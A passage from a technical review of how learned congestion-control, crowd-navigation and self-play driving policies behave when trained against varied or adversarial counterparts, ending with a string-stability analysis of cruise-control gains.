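The invented gain example from earlier helps explain the conflict. Suppose every sender sees the same spare capacity and takes a fraction $k$ of it at each step. With $N$ senders, the total change is $Nk$ times the spare capacity, so $N$ corresponds to the unknown amplification $g$. If $N$ is 1 or 2, the gain with the best worst-case performance is 0.67, and a lone sender takes up 95% of the spare capacity within three steps. If $N$ can be anything from 1 to 100, that gain falls to about 0.02, and a lone sender needs about 150 steps. But if 100 senders used a gain of 0.67, they would together try to take 67 times the spare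 capacity.

This exaggerates the difficulty, because a real sender gets some information about the other senders from the spacing of its acknowledgments. But it has little time to gather it. In these experiments each burst of sending lasted 1 second on average and a round trip took at least 150 ms, so a typical sender had fewer than seven round trips before it stopped again.

### An older rival made it pushier

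Next, the team varied the protocol that the other senders used. Most internet traffic used TCP, whose traditional versions increase their sending rate steadily until a packet is lost and then cut it sharply, so they tend to fill the queue. A protocol that tries to keep delay low slows down when the queue grows, and TCP then uses the room this leaves. Vegas, a delay-conscious protocol from 1994, works well when the other senders also use it but loses out to traditional TCP in this way. Sivaraman and colleagues say that this has discouraged people from adopting Vegas and similar protocols.

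They designed two protocols for a link of about 10 Mbps. The "TCP-naive" one trained only against copies of itself. The "TCP-aware" one trained against copies of itself half the time and against a traditional TCP sender the other half. They then tested each protocol against both kinds of sender.

When each protocol competed only with copies of itself, the TCP-naive protocol had 55% less queueing delay than the TCP-aware one and the same throughput. Against NewReno, a traditional version of TCP, the TCP-naive protocol did not get its fair share. The TCP-aware protocol did, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the naive one. It also reduced NewReno's delay.

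In slides for the August 2014 conference, the team called TCP compatibility "a double-edged sword." In a test where a TCP rival switched on after 5 seconds and off again after 10, the TCP-aware protocol kept a longer queue than the naive one while it was alone and a shorter one while TCP was active. It evidently responded to TCP's presence and was not simply the more aggressive of the two, but being ready for TCP still had a drawback.

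### Senders with different goals

In the last experiment, the counterparts had different objectives. One type of sender weighted throughput ten times as heavily as delay ($\delta = 0.1$), as a large download might, and the other weighted delay ten times as heavily as throughput ($\delta = 10$), as a video call might. The team first designed each type to share a link only with senders of its own type, and then designed the two types together for networks with up to two senders of each.

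When the separately designed types shared a network, the delay-sensitive sender had much longer delays than it did among its own kind. Designing the types together gave it lower delay and higher throughput on the mixed network, but the throughput-seeking sender lost throughput both there and when it ran only with its own kind. The second loss is a clear case of conservatism, because the sender held back for a counterpart that was not there. The delay-sensitive sender lost little performance among its own kind when it was designed for coexistence.

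The table compares the narrow and wide designs.

| What varied | Narrow design | Wide design | Cost of the wide design in the narrow case | Narrow design outside its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 22–44 Mbps | 1–1,000 Mbps | under 3% of throughput, 46% more queueing delay | deteriorates |
| Round-trip time | exactly 150 ms | 145–155 ms | none stated | very poor below 50 ms |
| Number of senders | 1–2 | 1–100 | lost throughput, no percentage given | long queues or heavy packet loss |
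| Rival protocol | own kind | own kind or TCP | queueing delay more than doubles, same throughput | squeezed out by TCP |
| Rival's goal (for the throughput-seeking sender) | own kind | own kind or delay-sensitive | lost throughput | causes long delays for the other sender |

### Why counterparts cost more

Preparing for a thousand-fold range of link speeds raised queueing delay by 46%, while preparing for one additional type of rival protocol raised it by about 120%. This is the clearest comparison because both mainly affected queueing delay, but the two experiments used different networks, so the exact ratio means little.

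The result for the number of senders is more likely due to the other senders' reactions than to the wide range of sending rates that the protocol needs. When one sender speeds up, 99 others may speed up at the same moment, while a faster link doesn't respond at all. With 100 senders, each one's fair share is a hundredth of what a lone sender could use, but a thousand-fold range of link speeds changes the fair share by even more, and it reduced performance only slightly.

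The experiments also show that training for difficult counterparts can make a controller either more timid or more assertive. The protocol trained for 1 to 100 senders became timid because taking capacity too fast is the main danger on a crowded network. Against TCP, the reverse problem is giving up too much capacity, so the TCP-aware protocol became more assertive than it needed to be when all the senders used it. A designer therefore can't tell how a protocol's behavior changed just from knowing that it was trained with "more aggressive counterparts".

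Sivaraman and colleagues caution that they simulated deliberately simple networks, that Remy's heuristic search may not find protocols close to the best possible, and that their conclusions may not apply to protocols designed in other ways. In their slides, they add that negative results may no longer hold with better learning methods. A better method might, for example, find a protocol that handles 100 senders without being slow when there is only one. However, poor search is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, because the 1-to-100 protocol came close to the ideal with larger numbers of senders.

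### Neural networks over wide ranges of networks

Later researchers replaced the table of rules with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, tested how such controllers cope with wide ranges of physical conditions. They trained Aurora, a controller that adjusts its sending rate at regular intervals, on three sets of ranges. The widest set included maximum link speeds of 0.1–100 Mbps, round-trip times of 10–400 ms, random packet loss of up to 5% and queues of 2–200 packets. The medium ranges were a third as wide, and the narrow ones a ninth.

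Each Aurora controller was tested on new networks drawn from its own training ranges. Aurora's advantage over BBR, a hand-designed protocol from Google, shrank rapidly as those ranges grew. With wide ranges, Aurora was still slightly better on average but did worse than BBR on a substantial share of the networks.

Xia and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn, not to caution. Each training update uses only a few dozen random networks, so when the range is wide, successive batches can differ greatly and change the controller in conflicting ways. Their method, Genet, therefore changes the order of training. It searches for conditions in which the controller falls furthest behind a hand-designed protocol such as BBR, adds them to the training mix, trains on the new mix and repeats. On the widest ranges, this improved congestion-control performance by 14–24% over ordinary training,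 so at least that much of the loss was avoidable without narrowing the ranges. Doubling the length of ordinary training did not close the gap.

This seems to conflict with the 2014 finding that training over a thousand-fold range of speeds reduced performance only slightly, but the experiments differ. Xia and colleagues widened five parameters at once, while Sivaraman and colleagues widened one. Aurora's reward also rises in proportion to throughput, so a 10% improvement on a 100 Mbps link counts a thousand times as much as the same improvement on a 0.1 Mbps link. The logarithmic score used in the 2014 work counts both equally. A controller trained with a proportional reward over a wide range may therefore neglect slow links for reasons unrelated to caution.

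### Polite senders lose to Cubic

The problem of polite senders being squeezed out has persisted in learned controllers. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compared four of them with Cubic and the third version of BBR, using real software on an emulated network. In one set of tests, one Cubic sender competed with one sender of another type on a 100 Mbps link. The tests varied the round-trip time and the size of the router's buffer, which limits how long the queue can get. The buffers held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the amount of data the link can carry in one round trip.

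Astraea, one of the learned controllers, is rewarded for sharing fairly and penalized for delay. It shared the link very evenly with copies of itself in the conditions it had trained on. Against Cubic, its share shrank as the buffer grew. With the largest buffer and round trips longer than 60 ms, Cubic took the entire link. As Cubic filled the queue, Astraea kept slowing down to reduce the delay.

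Sage, another learned controller, is a more worrying case because its developers did prepare it for Cubic. It learned from recordings of existing protocols, and its reward included a measure of how fairly each one shared with Cubic. Cubic still got most of the link when the buffer was 1 or 4 times the reference amount, and in longer runs Sage eventually had almost none of it. Including a competing protocol in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller will compete successfully with it, although the TCP-aware protocol of 2014 did.

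The same controller could also crowd out other senders. With the smallest buffer, a full queue adds little delay, so Astraea got little signal to slow down. When it competed with several Cubic senders with this buffer, it got at least ten times as much data through as the average Cubic sender. The results for Orca, a learned controller that adjusts Cubic's decisions, depended on whether it started before or after Cubic. With the medium buffer, it dominated Cubic if it started first and shared fairly if it started second. With the largest buffer, it got almost nothing if it started second.

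Hand-designed protocols have similar problems. According to the review of earlier work in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025), BBR is too aggressive toward protocols like Cubic when buffers are small and not aggressive enough when they are large. A designer who varies counterparts' behavior should therefore also vary buffer size, because it can determine which sender yields bandwidth.

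In one small experiment, a sender's apparent caution depended heavily on which other sender shared its link. In *Fair-Aurora*, a student course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) trained Aurora alone on simulated links with random packet loss of up to 5%. Two copies then shared a link quite evenly, with an average fairness score of 0.90, where 1 is a perfectly equal split and 0.5 means that one sender takes everything. Earlier researchers had reported a score below 0.5 for Aurora. Mbrice and Liu think the random loss taught their version to back off quickly, so that both copies did so together, but they did not check this by training a version without the loss. When the same controller shared a link with Cubic, it took 9.5 times as much of the link as Cubic did.

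They also tried to make Aurora share bandwidth more fairly. Quadrupling the penalty for lost packets reduced its advantage over Cubic to 5.2 times. A different penalty, for exceeding an estimated fair share, raised the advantage to 13 times, even though the researchers had chosen its strength for the best results against another Aurora. With an even stronger version of that penalty, the controller took 3.1 Mbps and left the other Aurora only 0.4 Mbps. Each version came from a single training run, so the exact numbers may not be reliable, but the results are a reason to tune how a controller shares bandwidth against more than one kind of counterpart.

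### Timid for lack of variety

Training on too little variety can also make a sender send too slowly. When Mazilu and colleagues changed the link speed and round-trip time every 10 seconds, Astraea achieved less than half of the best possible throughput. Its training had never included such changes within an episode. Astraea treats the shortest round-trip time it has measured as normal and anything longer as congestion, so it slowed down when the path became longer. Orca and Sage also did badly, and Cubic did best. A wider range of training conditions might have made the controllers send faster here.

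Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, found similar behavior in Orca. When they added random errors of up to 5% to its delay measurements, it sometimes kept sending slowly even though the queue was short and capacity was free. On another simulated link, without added noise, it repeatedly cut the congestion window to less than half of what Cubic proposed and failed to recover. They attribute this behavior to situations Orca never encountered in training.

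To fix this, they checked whole ranges of inputs during training instead of individual samples. A verification program calculates every decision the controller could make for any input in the range, and the controller loses reward according to how far the worst decision breaks a rule, such as not sending faster when the queue is long. The resulting controller cut 95th-percentile queueing delay by up to 78% compared with Orca, with similar use of the link. Guarding against the worst case therefore did not noticeably reduce link use, although the ranges covered network measurements rather than the behavior of a hostile rival.

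In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested responsiveness more directly. They trained an adversary to vary a link's speed between 1 and 96 Mbps in whatever way hurt a given controller most, with a limit on how abruptly the speed could change. Compared with random variation under the same limit, the worst traces reduced link use by 12 percentage points for Orca, 7 for Canopy, another learned controller, and 17 to 30 for the four hand-designed protocols.

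The learned controllers changed their congestion windows much more sharply than the others, and their changes followed the available capacity more closely. The researchers had first suspected that smoother adjustment explained these controllers' better results. TCP LP performed worst. Its designers made it cautious so that background transfers would give way to other traffic. When delay builds up, TCP LP cuts its window by half or more, then increases it so slowly that the next burst of capacity passes before TCP LP can use it. On a trace designed to hurt TCP LP, it used about 75% of the capacity, while Orca used 93%. TCP LP is hand-designed, so it is only an analogy for a network trained on a wide range, but it shows how a controller that backs off sharply and recovers slowly can leave capacity unused.

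Chen, Ahmed and colleagues then continued Orca's training with adversarial traces making up 20% of the mix. Orca's use of the link rose from 85% to 92% on the adversarial trace and from 94% to 95% on ordinary simulated traces, but queueing delay on the ordinary traces rose from 14 to 21 ms. As with the thousand-fold range of speeds in 2014, the drawback was in the queue, where a test that measured only throughput could easily miss it. The adversary controlled only the link's speed and no competing senders.

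## Do driving policies become too timid when other drivers vary widely?

Some driving policies hesitate too often, but experiments have not shown that the variety of other drivers is the cause. In the clearest case, a policy that had trained for 100 billion steps among drivers with randomly drawn preferences ran out of time in 23% of difficult traffic situations. It scored much better when researchers switched it to a more aggressive style, so it could still drive assertively after this training.

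### A robot that stops in a crowd

Years earlier, *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described a similar problem in robotics, called the freezing robot problem. When a planner rates every way forward through a crowd as unsafe, the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists. These planners are hand-designed, so they are only an analogy for trained policies.

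In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains how this happens. The planner predicts each person's path separately, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks. For example, if a person's walking speed is uncertain by 0.3 m/s, the robot has to allow for a 1.5 m error in their position after 5 seconds. In a busy room, the areas that people might occupy soon cover every route.

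The wide range of predictions seems to cause this, so engineers have tried to narrow it. Some built better models of how individuals walk. Others capped the uncertainty, since the robot replans before its predictions can go far wrong. Trautman agrees that narrower predictions help in sparse crowds but argues that they can't solve the problem in dense ones. Even if the planner knew everyone's future path exactly, those paths would take up space, and each additional person would leave less of it for the robot. The best remaining route therefore gets worse as the crowd grows, and uncertainty can only make it worse still.

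Suppose people are walking side by side with 40 cm gaps between them, and a robot 60 cm wide needs to get through. If their paths are fixed, the robot can't pass, even if it predicts their movements perfectly. But if two neighbors each move aside by 15 cm, the gap becomes 70 cm and the robot fits. People make room for each other like this all the time. In one of Trautman's cafeteria trials, a robot that did not expect any cooperation took a long detour around the crowd and hit the wall.

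It would be just as wrong to assume that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, because the robot would then drive straight at people. Trautman's planner instead predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate prediction for each person, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

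Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much room they keep, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 for two people in the same place and about 0.99 for two people $3h$ apart. The planner looks for the most likely combination, and the robot follows its own part. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

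Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a dining hall at Caltech. At densities near one person per square meter, the most complete version of the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative planner, so assuming nobody would cooperate did not make the robot safer.

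Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, accept this argument and steer their robot with a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy can learn that others make room, but only if they do so in the simulator. Whether simulated drivers react is a separate choice from how widely they vary, so a simulator full of cars that replay recorded paths could teach a policy to freeze even if the cars behave very similarly.

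### One hostile car ahead

Training against hostile drivers can also produce extreme caution. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained a neural network to follow another car on a highway. The network first learned to imitate a simulator's built-in driver, which aims for a headway of 2 seconds. A second network, the adversary, then controlled the car ahead and earned more reward as the follower's headway shrank. To keep every crash avoidable, the researchers limited the lead car to speeds between 12 and 30 m/s and to braking of at most 6 m/s².

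They then trained the follower further, solely to make the adversary do badly. In most versions, they added a penalty for departing from what the original driver would have done in the same situation. They tested each follower in ordinary highway traffic and against new adversaries trained for 2,500 episodes to defeat it.

| Training of the follower | Average headway, ordinary traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes with new adversaries |
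|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, with penalty | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning, with penalty | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 adversaries that keep learning, with penalty | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 25 adversaries that keep learning, with penalty | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 adversaries that keep learning, with penalty | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

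Without the penalty, the follower never crashed, but it barely followed the car ahead, staying an average of 585 meters behind. It had trained against only one driver, a hostile one, and nothing in its objective rewarded staying close. Training against a wide range of drivers therefore can't explain the large gap.

With 25 adversaries and the penalty, the follower kept the same headway as the original driver but crashed 90% less often. More variety among hostile drivers therefore made it safer. Crashes rose again with 50 adversaries, possibly because the total number of training episodes stayed the same, so the follower had less practice against each adversary.

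But every version with several adversaries also had the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety alone would have kept the follower close. Headway measures only the margin, and Kuutti and colleagues don't report how strongly each follower reacted to a given error. The penalty probably kept those reactions near the original driver's.

### One policy drives every car

In more recent work, one policy often drives all the cars in the simulation, a method called self-play. In Gigaflow, a simulator by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, each driver has randomly drawn preferences that the others can't see. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as self-play combined with domain randomization. The other cars also drive better as the policy improves, so training becomes harder without manual design.

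The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km in less than 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested it on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best specialized system on each.

This is evidence that a driver can train among very different drivers without becoming obviously timid. During training, the cars learned to take turns where lanes merge, turn left across oncoming traffic and clear gridlock. The nuPlan benchmark strongly rewards progress, so a very hesitant driver would struggle to score well.

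However, the network has no memory and receives only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, so it may still have driven more slowly than necessary as a compromise between drivers it couldn't distinguish. The benchmark scores are for a policy trained on one wide set of preferences, so they don't show how it would have driven after training on a narrower set.

Most of its remaining benchmark failures don't look like timidity either. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. In CARLA, gridlock accounted for a third of its infractions, but they attribute the gridlock to the simulator's own cars.

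Other self-play projects have had more mixed results. Sisask and colleagues trained policies that fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers traced the gap to faults such as exploiting the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs. *DriveZero* compared training with one learning car to training in which the same policy also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars. Average performance was about the same, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

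*SPACeR* (2025) raises a different concern, that driving policies learning only from each other may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It therefore adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human driving.

### Eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built BehaviorBench to measure how well driving policies cope with unfamiliar drivers. They argue that established benchmarks are too easy, since a simple planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can do very well on nuPlan. Their test uses 1,000 highly interactive situations and 1,000 random ones from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. One car runs the planner under test, while the others follow one of eight models.

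The tested car scores zero in a situation if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and on how well it keeps to its lane. A car that stands still can't be at fault in a collision, but it scores zero because it never reaches its goal.

The table gives scores out of 100 in the interactive situations. The rule-based planner is PDM, which won a 2023 planning competition but can't change lanes. The self-play policy trained only among copies of itself, all with the same preferences.

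| Traffic | How the other cars drive | Rule-based planner | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | by a standard car-following formula | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| Self-play | as copies of the tested self-play policy | 29.1 | 59.5 |
| SMART | by imitating human drivers | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| Replay | along recorded human paths, without reacting | 20.6 | 38.8 |
| Aggressive | as one policy in its aggressive style | 34.0 | 58.4 |
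| Normal | as the same policy in its normal style | 29.6 | 54.1 |
| Cautious | as the same policy in its cautious style | 16.5 | 44.3 |
| Mixed | in all three styles together | 24.6 | 51.5 |

The self-play policy did best among copies of itself. Throughout 100 billion steps of training, it caused almost no collisions when driving among those copies but about ten times as many among cars that followed the formula, where its collision rate did not steadily improve. So training on too little variety mainly led to collisions with unfamiliar drivers.

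In both sets of situations, cautious traffic was harder than aggressive traffic for all five planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested. In the interactive set, the self-play policy scored 14 points lower among cautious drivers. One reason is that cars that keep yielding can block the car behind them. A designer who assumes that only aggressive drivers are difficult would miss this problem.

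The policy that controlled the aggressive, normal and cautious traffic learned its styles the same way Gigaflow's drivers did, by training with ten randomly drawn settings. One setting, the penalty for a collision, varied uniformly between 0 and 3. The researchers could later choose a style by fixing the settings, without retraining the network.

When they had this policy drive the tested car among formula-driven traffic, the aggressive style both reached its goal and collided most often. The cautious style reached its goal least often but collided slightly more often than the normal style. They think hesitating in dense traffic can itself create dangerous situations.

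A planner can be more assertive at some times than at others. Distelzweig and colleagues combined the rule-based planner with the self-play policy, which takes over only when all 15 of the planner's proposed paths fail. In interactive situations with cautious traffic, this hybrid scored 47.6, compared with 16.5 for the rule-based planner alone and 44.3 for the self-play policy alone.

### Waiting until time runs out

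In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the failures that remain after very long self-play training. They took a policy trained for 100 billion steps among drivers with random preferences, set it to its normal style, and tested it on BehaviorBench. In the interactive situations, it reached its goal 68.4% of the time, ran out of time in 23.1% of cases, and caused a collision in 3.8%. Timeouts were also its main failure in the random situations, at 18.5%.

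Wei and colleagues say most of these failures happen because the car keeps yielding or gets stuck in a deadlock. In one example, it almost stopped among other cars, and in another it barely moved before a right turn. But an episode lasts only about 9 seconds, so some timeouts may be due to slow driving alone. Distelzweig and colleagues note that the aggressive style's target speed is close to the average speed in the recordings, which suggests the normal style drives more slowly than people do.

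CounterPlay gives the policy another chance at the situations it failed:

1. After a failure, go back to an earlier moment, at which the policy's own estimate of how well things would turn out was still fairly high.
2. Retry from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react as usual.
3. Keep a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other car has a new or earlier collision or leaves the road because of it.
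4. Run the chosen retry again with new random draws. If it still works, train the policy to drive that way in its normal style.

In 41% of the searches, at least one retry met the conditions in step 3, and 88% of the chosen retries also passed the second run. One billion more training steps with CounterPlay, 1% of the original amount, raised the policy's score in the interactive situations from 58.5 to 66.6. The same amount of ordinary self-play raised it only to 58.7. After CounterPlay, the policy completed 46% of the situations in which it had previously run out of time, compared with 5% after ordinary self-play.

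The change of style was essential. When every retry used the same style as the failed attempt, the score reached only 59.8. The policy could already solve many of these situations by driving in another style, but it didn't solve them in its normal style, and further practice among similar drivers hardly changed this.

The search could try several driving styles with the same neighbors and keep the best result, while a policy driving for the first time isn't told which neighbors it has. A successful retry therefore doesn't prove that the original caution was unreasonable. But much of the hesitation evidently wasn't making the car safer, since the improvement carried over to all eight kinds of traffic and at-fault collisions fell from 3.75% to 2.57%.

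Wei and colleagues also tested whether a more aggressive style would do as well. The table shows scores in the interactive situations, with the share of at-fault collisions in brackets.

| Policy | Normal style | Halfway | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 (3.75%) | 64.2 (4.03%) | 69.9 (4.38%) |
| After more self-play | 58.7 (2.17%) | 64.7 (2.75%) | 69.5 (3.12%) |
| After CounterPlay | 66.6 (2.57%) | 73.6 (1.79%) | 73.6 (1.92%) |

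Switching the original policy to its aggressive style raised the score by 11 points, a larger gain than CounterPlay achieved in the normal style, but it also caused more collisions. CounterPlay gave the better balance, since at the halfway setting it scored higher than the original policy did in any style and had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions.

Much of the hesitation depended on the preferences that the researchers gave the car. Changing the style changes neither the network nor the drivers it trained with, so the 11 points were available without narrowing any range. The wide range of other drivers had not forced the policy to be timid in every style, though it may still have made each style more cautious than it would otherwise have been.

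The kind of traffic also matters. In its normal style, the original policy scored 68.5 among aggressive drivers but 49.4 among cautious ones. CounterPlay's advantage over ordinary self-play was also smallest among cautious drivers, at 5.7 points, compared with 10 points among replayed cars. This would make sense if slow cars blocking the way caused many of the failures in cautious traffic, since a bolder style can't do much about that.

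### Is variety the cause?

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained two policies for 1.5 billion steps each. One used ordinary self-play, in which all drivers had the same preferences. The other used Gigaflow-style random weights on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

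They also tried a new method in which half of the drivers in each episode earn extra reward for confusing their three nearest neighbors. The method measures confusion by running the network five times with random parts switched off and checking how much the results differ. The other half earn the ordinary reward, and the final policy drives as they do. The table shows results on 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes in which the trained policy controlled every car.

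| Training | Score | Collisions | Left the road | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferences for all | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| Random preferences | 94.70% | 4.60% | 4.30% | 1.81% |
| Half of the drivers confuse others | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% | 0.20% |

With random preferences, the share of unfinished drives rose more than sevenfold. But the policy also collided more than twice as often and left the road almost five times as often, which doesn't look like caution. Marvi and colleagues think this happened because a single network had to learn incompatible goals, which would be an effect of the driver's own changing preferences rather than the variety of the drivers around it. The experiment varied both at once because one network drives every car.

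The method with confusing drivers better separates a driver's own goals from its neighbors' behavior, because drivers with the ordinary reward keep the same goals while half of their neighbors become more disruptive. The resulting policy finished slightly more drives than one trained with ordinary self-play, so it showed no sign of timidity. On nuPlan scenes it had not trained on, it scored 99.1%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary self-play. This is still not a clean test of variety, because the new method also changed the network and made the neighbors deliberately disruptive instead of drawing them from a wider range.

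The BehaviorBench results point the opposite way from the results with random preferences. After 100 billion training steps each, the self-play policy without varied preferences scored 50.2 in interactive situations, averaged over the eight kinds of traffic, while the policy with random preferences that Wei and colleagues started from scored 58.5. This comparison is also confounded, because the policy with random preferences was rewarded for comfort and lane keeping too, and both count toward the score.

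Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The policy with random preferences that did badly had about 1/67 as much training as the one that did well, and Gigaflow's policy trained for more than a trillion steps. Distelzweig and colleagues list the need for long training as a practical drawback of random preferences, along with having to choose the ranges to draw them from.

Wei and colleagues also varied the traffic slightly by letting older versions of the policy drive some of the cars. After one billion more steps, the score was 58.7, the same as with ordinary self-play. Older versions of a policy may not differ much from the current one, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a wide range of driver behavior.

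None of these experiments changes only how widely the other drivers vary. To isolate that effect, researchers could train a set of drivers with many different styles, then stop updating them. They could then train three new policies with identical rewards, networks and training time. One would meet only drivers near the middle of the set, another a moderate variety, and the third all of them. Testing all three among the same ordinary drivers would show whether variety makes a policy slower to merge. Repeating the test with much longer training would show whether any difference is due to caution or unfinished learning.

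### Stopped robotaxis

Robotaxi incidents can't settle the question either. Robotaxis stopped in San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025, but an observer on the street can't tell why a car has stopped. It may be obeying a hand-written rule for dark traffic lights, waiting for a remote operator, or following a trained policy that finds no safe way forward. Only the last could be related to the range of drivers in training.

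The same applies when an operator makes its cars more assertive. The operator could retrain them among different drivers, but it could also change a reward, a safety margin or a style setting like the one in CounterPlay. Linking a robotaxi's caution to randomization would require knowing which part of the system made the decision and how the operator had trained it.

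## Can a cautious controller destabilize the systems around it?

A cautious controller can destabilize the systems around it if it responds weakly and doesn't keep enough distance to compensate. One car with such a controller makes little difference in ordinary traffic, but in a line of them, a mild slowdown at the front can become hard braking at the back. Road tests of commercial cruise controls have found this repeatedly, and weak responses from many power plants have caused a related problem on electricity grids. A gentle response is not always harmful, though. In other experiments, cars that responded gently calmed the traffic around them.

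### Why a low gain looks safe

Control theory gives a good reason to lower a controller's gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, applies to two systems that act on each other, such as a controller and a neighboring driver. If each system is stable on its own and their gains multiply to less than 1, the pair is also stable, because a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop. A designer who knows only that a neighbor magnifies signals at most tenfold can therefore guarantee stability by using a stable controller with a gain below 0.1.

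Delay is another reason. Suppose a controller removes an error $x$ at a rate proportional to its size, but its measurement is $\tau$ seconds old:

$$\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Without the delay, the error dies out for any positive $k$. The delay can make the controller keep correcting after the error is gone, which creates an error in the opposite direction. These overshoots die out if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, and grow if it is higher. The highest stable gain is therefore about 1.57 per second with a delay of 1 second, and half that with a delay of 2 seconds. To avoid overshooting at all, $k\tau$ can be no more than about 0.37.

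Both arguments are about feedback loops, but a line of cars is mostly a chain. Each car reacts to the one ahead, but the car ahead doesn't react to it. Every car may eventually settle, even though the disturbance grows from one car to the next.

Whether a speed change grows along a chain of vehicles depends on the ratio of each follower's speed change to its leader's. For very slow changes this ratio is always 1, because a follower eventually has to match its leader's speed. Lowering the controller's gain, so that it brakes less hard for a given error, can't reduce the ratio for these slow changes and can push it above 1 for somewhat faster ones.

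### How a weak response amplifies a disturbance

Suppose a car follows another with a headway of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead permanently slows by 5 m/s. At the lower speed, the follower needs 7.5 m less space, so its gap can shrink by that much while it slows down. If the gap shrinks more, the follower has to drive slower than the leader for a while to widen it again. The car behind the follower then faces a bigger slowdown than the follower did.

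If the follower reacted only to the speed difference, a gain of 0.6 would use up 8.3 m, slightly more than the distance available. A gain of 0.3 would use up 16.7 m.

The exact condition comes from the car-following rule in the first section. Let $s$ now be the spacing beyond the fixed standstill distance, $k_1$ the gain on spacing and $k_2$ the gain on speed difference:

$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - T v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)$$

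The spacing changes at the rate $v_{\text{lead}} - v$, so differentiating the rule once removes $s$:

$$\ddot v = k_1\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v) - k_1 T\,\dot v + k_2\,(\dot v_{\text{lead}} - \dot v)$$

Now let the leader's speed swing gently around its average. Writing $z$ for each derivative and collecting terms gives the transfer function, which relates the follower's swing to the leader's:

$$G(z) = \frac{k_2 z + k_1}{z^2 + (k_2 + k_1 T)\,z + k_1}$$

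For a swing of frequency $\omega$, in radians per second, we set $z = i\omega$. The squared ratio of the two swings is then

$$|G|^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_2 + k_1 T)^2\omega^2}$$

The swing does not grow if the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Their difference is $\omega^2\left[\omega^2 + k_1(k_1T^2 + 2k_2T - 2)\right]$. For very slow swings the $\omega^2$ inside the brackets is negligible, so the difference is never negative only if

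$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \ge 2$$

A line of cars that meets this condition is string stable. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) uses the same condition with both sides divided by two, and notes that the gains researchers have fitted to commercial cars do not meet it.

The left-hand side increases with each of the two gains and with the headway, so in this model a weaker response always brings the line closer to instability, and a longer headway can compensate. The table compares three designs. Its last column is the number of vehicles per hour one lane can carry at 30 m/s (108 km/h), assuming each stopped car takes up 7 m, including the gap in front of it.

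| Gains ($k_1$, $k_2$) | Headway $T$ | $k_1T^2 + 2k_2T$ | Largest growth per car | Lane capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.36 | none | 2,080 |
| 0.125, 0.3 | 1.5 s | 1.18 | 7% | 2,080 |
| 0.125, 0.3 | 2.27 s | 2.01 | none | 1,440 |

Halving both gains makes the line of cars unstable. Each car then amplifies slow swings by up to about 7%, so a swing can roughly double over ten cars. The swings that grow most repeat about every 30 seconds, while those that repeat more often than about every 20 seconds shrink. A test with quick jolts of the brake could therefore miss the problem.

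Lengthening the headway to about 2.27 seconds makes the line stable again, but it reduces the lane's capacity by 31%.

The gain on speed difference matters most. Halving only the gain on spacing leaves the total at 2.08, which is still stable, but halving only the gain on speed difference gives 1.46, which is unstable.

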